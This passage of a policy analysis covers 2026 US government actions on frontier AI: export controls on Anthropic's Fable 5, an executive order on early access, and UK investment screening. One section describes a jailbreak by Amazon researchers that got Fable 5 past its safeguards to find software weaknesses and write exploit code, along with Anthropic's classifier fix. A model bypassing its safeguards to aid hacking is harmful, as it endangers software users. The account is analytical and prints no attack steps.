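Congress has been considering a bill that addresses this gap. On 12 January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS license remote access to controlled items as well as their export. At the time, BIS did not treat cloud computing services as exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

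Critics of the Anthropic order argue that the House would not have needed to vote for the bill if Commerce already had the power it used. The vote is suggestive but not conclusive evidence, because legislators sometimes clarify a power that an agency arguably already has, and one chamber's vote does not settle what a 2018 law means. The bill's supporters have also described the gap cautiously. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), the announcement of the Senate version by Senator Dave McCormick's office, states only that the 2018 Act "does not explicitly address" remote access.

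The bill might not have authorised the Anthropic order anyway. It mainly targets Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in foreign data centres because they cannot buy them. The Senate version applies to "cloud infrastructure services", a term that IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* calls too narrow even for that purpose. It is at best unclear whether the Senate version would cover a company that lets people send prompts to its own model. The House version refers more generally to remote access to "items", but BIS would still have to establish that the model was a controlled item.

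The bill has not become law. After the House passed it, it went to the Senate Banking Committee (Latham & Watkins, 2026), and the Senate had still not passed it by late November (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach three other export-control bills to the annual defence bill. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) does not list the Remote Access Security Act among them. If the Senate doesn't pass the Act before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

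Commerce has meanwhile addressed part of the rental problem by regulating chips. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence for certain chip shipments to foreign data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in countries including China. The rule doesn't settle whether using a model is an export.

### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. Legion is an American company that makes software for litigation lawyers. Its developers include Canadians who work from Canada, so the order would have cut them off even if Anthropic had kept access open for its American users. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's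 advanced models*, arguing that it could never regain the ground lost to competitors in those weeks.

Legion asked the court to cancel the order and bar the government from enforcing it. It argued that Lutnick had exceeded his authority under the export-control statute. It also cited the separate economic sanctions law, which protects "informational materials" such as publications. The sanctions argument seems unlikely to have succeeded, since Lutnick had not relied on that law. The export-control argument was much stronger and might have required a court to decide whether remote use is an export.

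Legion dropped the case once access returned. Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, reported the dismissal at the end of July in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Shutzer, one of its lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". That question is still open, and a case over a short-lived order is unlikely to settle it, because the government can lift the restriction before a judge rules.

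### What the Amazon researchers found

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to bypass its safeguards and identify weaknesses in software. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the concern to the administration, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the threat was. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said a "highly credible trusted partner" had demonstrated a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed export controls only after Anthropic refused. Lutnick's letter contained no details about the threat. Anthropic complained on 12 June that it had received only verbal evidence,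 and described the findings as a few minor, already known weaknesses.

Anthropic then repeated the work with weaker models and reported that they could identify the same weaknesses. These models included Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. In one case, Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a weakness. All eight other models that Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models.

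These tests are good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers little new help. Anthropic ran them on its own product while trying to get it back on sale, but other researchers could check the claim because most of the eight models were publicly available. The tests are weaker evidence about what else the technique might have unlocked, since it got past the model's safeguards even if the answers it produced were of little use. Anthropic replies that the technique unlocked only one borderline behaviour, which is part of routine defensive work, and none of the abilities unique to Mythos.

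This reply depends on how Anthropic sets Fable's classifiers, which deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless to leave a safety margin around the dangerous ones. If the Boston hospital's computer staff asked Fable to look for flaws in the patient-records software, the classifiers might stop them, even though they meant to protect patients. According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique got into this margin but no further. It also says no one had found a universal jailbreak for Fable, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour.

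In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic mentioned only that the technique had identified weaknesses. It first mentioned the exploit code in its account of 30 June. The code brings the findings a little closer to Sacks's description, but it is hard to call code a cyber weapon when even Haiku 4.5 can write it.

The government had also tested Fable itself before the release and approved it, according to a person close to Anthropic quoted in the Miami Herald. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department, according to S&P Global (2026). Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were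 extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true if officials thought that even strong safeguards were not enough for a model this capable. In that case, though, a single narrow bypass would hardly have changed their assessment.

Amazon hosts Claude, supplies Anthropic with computing power and is a major investor in the company, but it also has its own models and a planned stake in OpenAI. It stood to lose from a shutdown of Fable, so the report is less likely to have been simply an attack on a competitor. There is also nothing improper about a host testing the models it sells. But the government could have asked an independent laboratory to repeat the work before acting on it.

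Some people suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Department of War. Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and GPT-5.5 stayed on sale even though Anthropic found that the model could reproduce the results. But officials also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 later that month, so their concern about hacking evidently extended to other developers. The evidence is consistent with officials having a real fear of hacking and acting on it more readily because they already distrusted Anthropic.

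### What Anthropic changed and promised

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8. This is a strange remedy because, in Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same weaknesses. The change protects Fable's safety margin but probably does little to keep this information from anyone.

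Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, but hasn't published how often. Even a low error rate would matter. Suppose programmers send Fable a million requests, 100 of which use the Amazon technique, and the classifier wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless requests. It would stop nearly all of the 100, but would also divert about 1,000 harmless requests to the weaker model, ten for each one it was meant to catch. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained within days of Fable's return that it performed worse than before.

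Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release. Anthropic staff will work alongside the testers. The company will notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks, share its reports on misuse before publishing them, and set aside computing power for government research. It also set up a programme for outside researchers to submit jailbreaks, and began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a shared scale for judging their severity.

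These commitments appear in a company announcement, so outsiders cannot tell whether they were formal conditions for lifting the order. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. It also notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a strong reason to settle. The new classifier addressed the specific jailbreak, but most of the promises concern future models, and officials obtained them while the current one was off the market.

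### The reaction abroad

The order treated America's allies the same as its adversaries, so a hospital in London needed the same licence as a military-intelligence office in Moscow. European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the case "further underlines Europe's need for technological sovereignty". CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, reported that Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament who used to work for Meta, said Europe could not keep relying on access that a foreign government can switch off overnight. The European Union had just announced a plan to depend less on American cloud services, chips and AI models. Business Today reported in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ban sparks lawsuit against US Commerce Department* that the order strengthened calls in India for home-grown models and computing infrastructure.

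At the G7 summit in France that month, Lutnick proposed giving "trusted partners" privileged access to the latest American models. This would help the allies it included, but CEPA points out that Washington could remove them at will. The proposal therefore wouldn't solve the problem Salla described. The London hospital would be safer keeping a fallback model that it can run itself, even if that model is less capable than Fable. The more foreign customers do this, the less influence American export controls will have over them, so orders meant to protect America's lead in AI could weaken that lead.

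### Who decided, on what grounds, and who could object

Lutnick signed the order, and no other department had to agree. When a company applies for an export licence, the State, Defense and Energy departments normally review the application. Kessler told Congress that "is informed" letters don't require their formal sign-off and that this one had no interagency review. Letting one department act first is reasonable, because an emergency power has to be quick. Leaving the other departments out for the following 18 days is harder to justify, because their technical experts could have checked the evidence in that time.

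The legal trigger for the order was an "unacceptable risk" of diversion to foreign military intelligence. Lutnick did not identify the use he feared or explain how the jailbreak made it more likely, so nobody outside the government could check whether the condition was met, and Anthropic could not know what it had to fix. The company argued that if one narrow jailbreak is enough, the government could halt nearly every new model, because every safeguard in the industry has a similar weakness. This seems right, although it doesn't follow that narrow jailbreaks are always harmless. A useful trigger would have to depend on what the jailbreak lets an attacker do.

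The order was much broader than the problem warranted. It stopped people from using Fable for medical letters, contracts and homework because of a possible weakness in its restrictions on hacking. Yet it did not cover weaker models, including those that produced the same results in Anthropic's tests. Lutnick could have required a licence only for the countries named in Section 744.22, or asked Anthropic to send all cybersecurity requests to an older model until it had a better classifier. Users could have evaded these measures by disguising their location or intent. But the second would also have addressed the reported danger among American users, which an export control cannot do directly.

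Anthropic had no independent body to appeal to quickly. It could apply for a licence, but only to the department that had just imposed the requirement. It could also have sued, but a court would probably have taken longer than the two weeks that negotiation took to restore access for the first users. HSF Kramer concludes that cooperation may get companies faster and better results than litigation. This is sensible advice for a single company, but it means that the government's legal theory goes unexamined whenever a company puts restoring its product ahead of challenging the order.

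On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked who could restore access and by what criteria, and whether the department had followed the public notice and interagency process that Section 4817 requires for controls on emerging technology. They requested a reply by 26 June but could not compel one by then. Lutnick partly reversed the order that day.

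Anthropic repeated in its statement of 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, as Amodei had argued days before, but through a transparent statutory process grounded in technical facts. Kessler told the House committee in July that he expected more rules on releasing frontier models. He cited the president's executive order of 2 June, which provides for voluntary testing before release, and warned that BIS has "tools at our disposal" if developers do not follow it.

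## The White House's say over who gets early access

The executive order that Kessler cited grew out of a dispute in April 2026, when the White House objected to a developer's choice of customers. No law or written procedure covered the dispute.

### The dispute over Mythos Preview

On 7 April Anthropic announced that about 50 companies and organisations that manage critical infrastructure would get Claude Mythos Preview. It then proposed adding roughly 70 more. Administration officials told the company they opposed this, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report. Some government agencies already had the model, and the administration was trying to get it to more of them.

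The officials told Anthropic that their reason was security. Some of them also worried that Anthropic didn't have enough computing power to serve 70 more organisations without slowing down the government's own use of the model. A single unnamed source reported this second concern, and the government may never have raised it with Anthropic.

The security concern was reasonable. Anthropic was already investigating possible unauthorised access to Mythos, and each new partner is another place where an outsider might get in. Suppose every partner has a 1% chance per year of letting this happen. The chance that at least one of them does is then

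1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39% with 50 partners, and 1 − 0.99^120 ≈ 70% with 120.

More partners would also find more flaws, and some people in the industry already doubted that anyone could write, test and install all the patches. But the 70 organisations presumably had flaws of their own, and denying them the model left those flaws in place while other developers' models were getting better at hacking. Security is therefore a good reason to reject an organisation with careless staff, but a weaker reason to reject all 70. The Journal's report does not show whether officials considered them individually.

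I don't think the concern about computing power can justify a refusal. The government was acting as a customer that wanted good service, which it could get by reserving capacity. Suppose Anthropic sets aside a fifth of its capacity for the government and divides the rest equally among its partners. With 50 partners, each gets 1.6% of the total. With 120, each gets about 0.7%, and the government still has its fifth. The expansion shrinks the existing partners' shares, and they can raise that with Anthropic. The shortage was also temporary, since Anthropic had just agreed to get more computing power from Amazon, Google and Broadcom.

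An agency fighting off a cyberattack might need more than its usual share of computing power for a few days, but that would justify giving it priority only for those days. If officials can turn away other customers to protect their own supply, they have a conflict of interest. A rejected hospital, for example, also couldn't fix the problem by improving its security, because it would still be using computing power that an agency wanted.

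The Journal's report mentions no legal power behind the objection. Anthropic had enlarged Project Glasswing by early June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, but it is unclear whether officials had changed their minds by then.

### Section 3 of the executive order

President Trump was due to sign an order on frontier models on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. He signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The lobbying firm BGR found two notable changes from the draft. The signed order gives the government early access to a model for up to 30 days instead of up to 90 (some industry officials had wanted 14), and it adds the Secretary of Commerce to the officials to be consulted.

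Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers new models. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, 60 days to set up a benchmark and a framework.

Clause (a) covers the benchmark, a classified process for measuring a model's skill at cyber operations. The agencies must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA. Only hacking ability counts, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at breaking into computers would not be covered.

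Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the threshold is also classified and that officials share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". A company may therefore have to ask officials whether its model exceeds the threshold, whereas it can work out whether a model exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations.

The first part of clause (b) lets a developer approach the government while a model is still under development and find out whether the model is covered. The order does not require anyone to ask.

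The second part lets developers give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". The public may have to wait longer than the partners, though news reports often describe the period as 30 days before release. If a developer plans to give its partners the model on 1 October, the government could have it from 1 September. If the public release follows two weeks after the partners' access begins, a hospital that isn't a partner gets the model on 15 October, more than six weeks after the government did. The order doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model before the public does. It also gives the government no power to stop the release if the tests go badly.

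Access comes with conditions on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and "use". The conditions on use could matter a good deal, because the NSA also breaks into foreign computers to gather intelligence. An agency with a month of exclusive access to a model that finds software flaws could report those flaws to the manufacturers or keep them for its own use. The order leaves this question to the framework.

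Under the third part of clause (b), developers "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners" for early access. The aims are "secure innovation" and better cybersecurity for critical infrastructure. The government's involvement could help small organisations that a developer would overlook. Section 2 of the order directs CISA to make it easier for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. But the order does not specify who has the final say if the developer and the government disagree about a partner. It also creates no way for organisations to apply, and gives rejected organisations no right to reasons or an appeal.

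Clause (c) provides that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models, but it does not limit agencies' powers under other laws, which section 5 of the order expressly preserves. Commerce could therefore impose its export order on Anthropic ten days later without contradicting the text. Under section 5, the order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer that felt forced to seek permission could not sue under clause (c). It would have to argue that the agency had no power to act. Just Security expects that argument to succeed against an actual permit system, because the order invokes no statute that would support one.

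### GPT-5.6

OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6 in late June. The framework was not due for another five weeks, and Anthropic's Fable 5 was still offline. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration asked the company to stagger the release and approve access customer by customer. On 26 June OpenAI announced a limited preview. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day.

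It isn't clear how much control officials had over the list of customers. OpenAI's announcement described "trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean only that OpenAI sent over the names, not that anyone in government approved each one. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) went further and described the partners as entities that the federal government had vetted. The difference may have been small in practice, since an official who receives a list can still object to a name on it.

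On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. General release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

The restriction departed from the design of the order, which gives the government access to a model before the partners (section 3). OpenAI had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities before 26 June, but the government's influence continued after the partners had access, and officials apparently also decided when that stage could end. The order does not describe such a role for the government.

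The delay did much less damage than the shutdown of Fable 5 because it did not interrupt any service already in use, such as a hospital's system for writing discharge letters. Companies outside the preview did, however, start 13 days behind competitors inside it. The benefit to the public is hard to judge because the government has not explained what it examined in those 13 days or what had changed by the end of them.

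### The claim that officials now choose the partners

On 17 July CNBC, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use the latest models. Until then, Anthropic had chosen the members of Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had chosen those of Daybreak, its own early-access programme for cybersecurity. One of the sources said the government would have to explicitly approve the partners in future. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reprints the story.

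A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that the government does not approve releases, that testing and meetings are voluntary, and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the ...".

CNBC's source linked the new approvals to Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House had launched three days earlier. Public descriptions of Gold Eagle do not support that link. According to *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026), it is meant to stop companies from duplicating work on the same flaws, check that reported flaws are real, and decide which to fix first. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, an analysis by a law firm, adds that participation is voluntary and that the clearinghouse does not alter the section 3 process. The joint selection in clause (b) would be a more natural basis for officials to approve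 partners. The source may have confused two programmes that involve many of the same agencies, or officials may have been planning to use Gold Eagle in ways they had not announced.

The denial is not convincing either, because "entirely" is too strong for that summer. No published rule requires approval, but Altman had announced three weeks earlier that OpenAI was limiting its launch at the government's request, and the administration had just kept two Anthropic models offline by order. OpenAI's public confirmation of the request is good evidence that officials could delay a launch. The claim that they must approve every partner rests on two anonymous sources. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) repeats this claim in stronger terms, but it relies on CNBC's reporting and so adds no separate confirmation.

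### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the framework on time, but did not publish it. Many people had expected to read the framework, because the order makes only the benchmark secret. An official told Axios that the absence of classification "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft of the framework, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that they had not seen the details of the finished version before the White House presented it to companies on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September reports that attendees could not scan or photograph the document, and companies have largely had to rely on memory since.

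Most of what is known comes from people who were briefed on those meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August reported that the framework defines a covered model as a closed model (one whose weights the developer does not release) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". One source told Axios that the definition amounts to the government telling developers they will know when they are making a new frontier model. The wording also seems broader than the order's, which concerns only hacking.

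During the 30 days, the models must stay in high-security environments, with limits on which employees can use them and detailed logs of who does. Officials from several parts of the administration join the review. The White House reportedly encouraged companies to submit nearly final models. This makes the tests more informative, because later training can change what a model does. But if testers find a serious problem in a finished model, the developer has little time to fix it before the planned launch.

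The framework excludes open models and does not restrict them after release. This leaves a large gap, because early review would be most useful for models whose weights nobody can recall once they are published. The administration may have seen little point in including them when strong open models also come from China, where developers would have no reason to take part.

Unanswered questions include who the trusted partners are and whether allied governments can be among them. When Axios asked, the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not respond (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October and that it was unclear whether it stops developers from sharing a model with foreign governments.

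Companies that the White House did not brief must decide whether to take part in a process whose terms they can't read, while their largest competitors helped edit the draft. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups has called for the framework to be published, and that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports a similar concern among critics, that the government may be quietly deciding which companies get a head start. The exclusion of open models reduces the harm to some of the unbriefed companies, but not to small companies with closed models.

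Little is publicly known about the government's role in launches since then. OpenAI released Astra in early September, even though it was the first model to reach the company's own highest threshold for cybersecurity risk. The framework did not prevent the launch of a model very capable of hacking, but outsiders cannot tell whether officials tested it, asked for changes or helped choose its first users. Days after the launch, Axios's sources still did not know how companies should approach the government or who would review the models, which suggests the process was still far from routine.

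The administration's public emphasis has since shifted to companies' own controls. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, committing to safety policies, audits and outside evaluations. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) calls this a move in the opposite direction from June. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies met officials again on 3 December and agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year. They also aimed to have board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027. None of the White House's announced milestones concerns early access or trusted partners, and the accord does not appear to replace the August framework.

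The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, has meanwhile become less independent. Officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials cited in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The centre, whose new name includes "super intelligence", has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Closer ties to the White House might bring more money and attention to the centre, which needs both on a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. But a developer that believes officials are holding back its model for political reasons would now find it harder to get an independent test result to support its case.

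### Is this licensing without a law?

The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, argues that the administration has built the equivalent of a licensing system without authority from Congress. Adam Conner, who wrote both its article and the October one in Lawfare, concedes that no single step amounts to licensing but argues that the steps combined do. The government asks a developer to limit a release, and the developer complies because it has just seen what happened to Anthropic. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate and that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model, but he objects to a president doing so alone and in secret.

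Under a licensing system, a developer needs permission and is penalised for going ahead without it. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI waited for what looked like permission, but nobody is known to have threatened it with a penalty. Anthropic was penalised in June, if Sacks is right that the export order followed the company's refusal to fix or withdraw Fable. Together the cases look like licensing, but there are only two, and they happened within a month of each other, before the framework existed.

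The administration's main defence is that the companies agreed, which is true of testing. Anthropic and OpenAI have let government researchers examine their models before release since 2024, and the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, points out that such sharing needs no new law. But letting the government test a model is a much smaller concession than letting it influence who may buy the model, so agreement to the first is poor evidence of agreement to the second. Agreement also means more when it is safe to refuse. Refusing may have been safe in the spring, since Glasswing grew despite the White House's objection, but after 12 June a developer had good reason to treat a request as an instruction. OpenAI might have agreed anyway, because it already restricted some of its cybersecurity tools, but Altman's "bad news" suggests it would not have chosen the delay itself.

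The other defence is that early access gives the people who maintain software time to find and repair some of its flaws before criminals get the new model. Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Much of the software that companies and governments rely on is open-source, and volunteers with little time or money often maintain it. In 2021 a single flaw in such software left hundreds of millions of devices open to attack.

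I find this a persuasive case for early access, and it also supports a public role in choosing the partners. Developers have often included their big corporate customers, while the government has better reasons to think of a rural hospital or a water company. But the argument supports adding organisations to the list, and in April officials tried to keep 70 off it. Their objection gave those organisations less time to repair any flaws they had. A better rule might let officials nominate partners freely but require written reasons when they object to one.

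A delay also gives defenders time only until someone releases a comparable model that the government cannot hold back. On 17 July, three weeks after the GPT-5.6 preview began, the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that had largely caught up with GPT-5.6 and Fable, according to CNBC. Sacks said that this is "how you lose the AI race". Rough equality on general benchmarks does not prove that Kimi K3 is as good at hacking. Still, defenders would be unwise to count on more than a few weeks, and many hospitals take longer than that to install a patch.

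The risk of abuse is the main reason to want more than informal requests. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in June that the partner clause could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Conner imagines officials approving the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and rejecting the Democratic one. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but because the list and criteria are unpublished, it could happen without the excluded party finding out. There is also no formal decision that a court could easily review, because officials only make a request and the company takes the final step.

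Officials could reduce this risk without revealing their tests. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable, and points to long-standing practice in export controls. The government published the encryption key length or processor performance above which a product needed attention, but kept its assessment methods classified. De Mooy suggests a similar public threshold for AI, based on computing power or particular hacking abilities. Developers would then know in advance whether to expect a review. A developer might train its model to stay just below the threshold, but officials could set it low, since crossing it would only trigger the classified tests. The hospital would still need separate rules on how partners are chosen to understand why another hospital got access first, because the threshold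 applies only to models.

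## Government powers to block the sale or licensing of technology

Governments already decide case by case whether to let someone buy a company or technology that matters to national security. This practice, called investment screening, is older than frontier AI and much more formal than the White House's dealings with developers. The UK's version is the most relevant here because it covers licences as well as company sales. Under the *National Security and Investment Act* (2021), in force since January 2022, a minister can stop, change or undo a deal after judging its risks.

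### What the minister can review

The minister can act only on a "trigger event", which happens when someone gains control of an organisation or an asset. Foreign organisations count if they operate in the UK or supply customers there. The buyer can be of any nationality. In the year to March 2026, buyers associated with the UK accounted for 72% of the notifications the government accepted, according to National Law Review's *Fifth NSI Act Annual Report*.

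A buyer gains control of a company when its shares or votes rise above 25%, rise above 50%, or reach 75%. It also gains control if its votes let it pass or block a class of resolution, or if it becomes able to influence the company's policy materially. Suppose an investor buys into a London company that develops medical AI, and its votes always match its shares:

| The investor's stake goes from | Trigger event? | Must the investor notify the government first? |
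|---|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | Only if it gains material influence, for example through board seats | No |
| 20% to 30% | Yes | Yes |
| 30% to 45% | No | No |
| 45% to 60% | Yes | Yes |
| 60% to 75% | Yes | Yes |

The rules on assets are broader. Assets include ideas, information and techniques with economic value, and the Act gives source code, algorithms, databases and software as examples. Someone gains control of an asset by acquiring a right that lets them use it, use it more than before, or direct how others use it. This is much weaker than control in the everyday sense, since a company with an ordinary software licence "controls" the software even if the owner has sold the same licence to a hundred others. The asset must have a link to the UK, but using it to supply customers there is enough. Private individuals acting outside their trade are exempt, unless the asset is land or appears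 on certain export-control lists.

### From notification to final order

The Act requires buyers to notify the government before purchasing a company that carries on listed activities in the UK in any of 17 sensitive areas, including AI. If the buyer completes the purchase without approval, the deal is void and the buyer may have committed an offence. The duty to notify does not cover asset deals, but either party can notify the government of one voluntarily.

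Once the government accepts a notification as complete, the minister has 30 working days to clear the deal or "call it in" for a full assessment. The minister can call in a deal only on reasonable suspicion that it may create a risk to national security. The minister can also call in a deal that nobody notified, within six months of learning of it and no more than five years after it happened. The five-year limit does not apply if the buyer had a duty to notify.

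The assessment can last 30 working days, then another 45, then longer if the buyer agrees. The count pauses while the minister waits for information he has demanded. During the assessment, he can issue an interim order to stop the parties from doing anything that would make the decision pointless, such as handing over the software.

To issue a final order, the minister must be satisfied on the balance of probabilities that the deal creates a risk, reasonably consider the order necessary and proportionate, and take account of what the parties say. The minister can prohibit the deal, unwind it or attach conditions, and can appoint someone to supervise compliance. The order must give reasons and explain how to ask for changes or seek judicial review, though the minister can leave out sensitive material. Judicial review is narrower than an appeal. A court examines whether the minister acted lawfully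 and rationally, and does not decide afresh whether the deal is dangerous. "National security" has no statutory definition, which Mondaq's *The National Security And Investment Act 2021* describes as unhelpful and which presumably makes such a challenge harder.

Ministers rarely intervene. In 2025–26 the government received 1,324 notifications and called in 60 deals, six of which nobody had notified. It issued nine final orders, only one of which prohibited a deal, a joint venture that would have transferred graphene technology to a Chinese investor. Buyers associated with China were involved in about 2% of accepted notifications but a third of the final orders. Not notifying a deal is a poor way to avoid scrutiny, because three of the nine orders concerned deals that nobody had notified, according to A&O Shearman's *Business as usual?*.

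### The changes planned in 2026

The current definition of the AI sector can cover companies that merely use AI. After a 2025 consultation, the government announced in March 2026 that it would generally require notice only for purchases of companies that create or modify AI systems, according to its *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026). Routine use of AI licensed from another company would no longer bring a company under the requirement. The government also plans to require notice for purchases of third-party data centres and some cloud companies, which will matter more for AI as hosts become more important.

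The current rules stay in force until new regulations take effect. As of September 2026, the government had not yet put those regulations before Parliament, according to Mondaq. The changes would not alter the definition of a trigger event, so the minister could still call in deals outside the listed sectors.

### The University of Manchester's licence

The first deal that the government blocked under the Act was a licence that the parties did not have to notify the government of, as Stevens & Bolton's *First blocking of asset deal under NSI Act* (2022) points out. The University of Manchester had agreed to license the technology behind two vision sensors, SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7, to Beijing Infinite Vision Technology Company. The sensors process images on the chip and output the results instead of the raw images, which is useful for robots. The licence would have let the company develop, manufacture,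 use and sell products based on them.

The university told UKTN that it had itself referred the agreement to the government (*UK blocks University of Manchester robot vision deal with Chinese firm*, 2022). On 20 July 2022 the business secretary, Kwasi Kwarteng, prohibited the transfer. The UK government's *Publication of notice of final order* (2022) gives his reasons in a few lines: the technology had both civilian and military uses, it could be used to build defence or technological capabilities, and those capabilities "may present national security risk".

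The public explanation is thin, since the notice does not name a weapon the sensors might help to build or connect the company to the Chinese armed forces. But the concern had some basis. According to Alston & Bird's *Sending a signal* (2022), the researchers had written in a funding proposal that small drones with such vision would find "both civilian and military applications in reconnaissance and search-and-rescue operations".

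The case also shows that the minister can meet the balance of probabilities test without finding that harm is likely. He only has to find that a risk of harm probably exists. If he was confident that there was a 5% chance of the sensors ending up guiding military drones, he could meet the test. The main limit on his power therefore has to be the requirement that an order be proportionate.

He could have allowed the licence on condition that the company made only civilian products. But an order can govern a person's conduct abroad only if they are British, live in the UK or do business there. It would have been hard to enforce a promise by a company in Beijing, but easy to enforce an order against the university.

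In January 2023 the government varied the order to clarify the university's obligations regarding its employees and to let it share the technology in certain circumstances if the minister agreed. The ban on the Beijing licence stayed in place, and the government's page on the case shows no later revocation.

### Three AI deals under the Act

If an American company buys all of the London medical AI company, it must notify the government and wait for a decision. The minister can block the purchase or attach conditions, such as keeping research in the UK or restricting who can copy the weights. If the target were instead an American developer that only sells access to British customers, the minister could still call in the deal for review, but the buyer would have no duty to notify because the developer carries on no AI activity in the UK.

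Suppose the London company stays independent but licenses a copy of its model weights to a company abroad. The Act does not mention weights, but they are information with economic value and probably also software. The licensee acquires a right to use them, so the deal should be a trigger event for the same reason as the Manchester licence. No one has to notify the minister, however, so he would depend on a voluntary referral or on hearing about the licence some other way, and by then the licensee might have the files. He could order the licensee to delete them, but only if it had the necessary links to the UK.

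The call-in procedure is poorly suited to weights published for anyone to download. Each business that downloads them arguably gains control of an asset, but a call-in notice covers one trigger event and must go to the named acquirer. Before publication, nobody knows who the acquirers will be. The Act probably does not cover theft, since a thief acquires no right to the weights.

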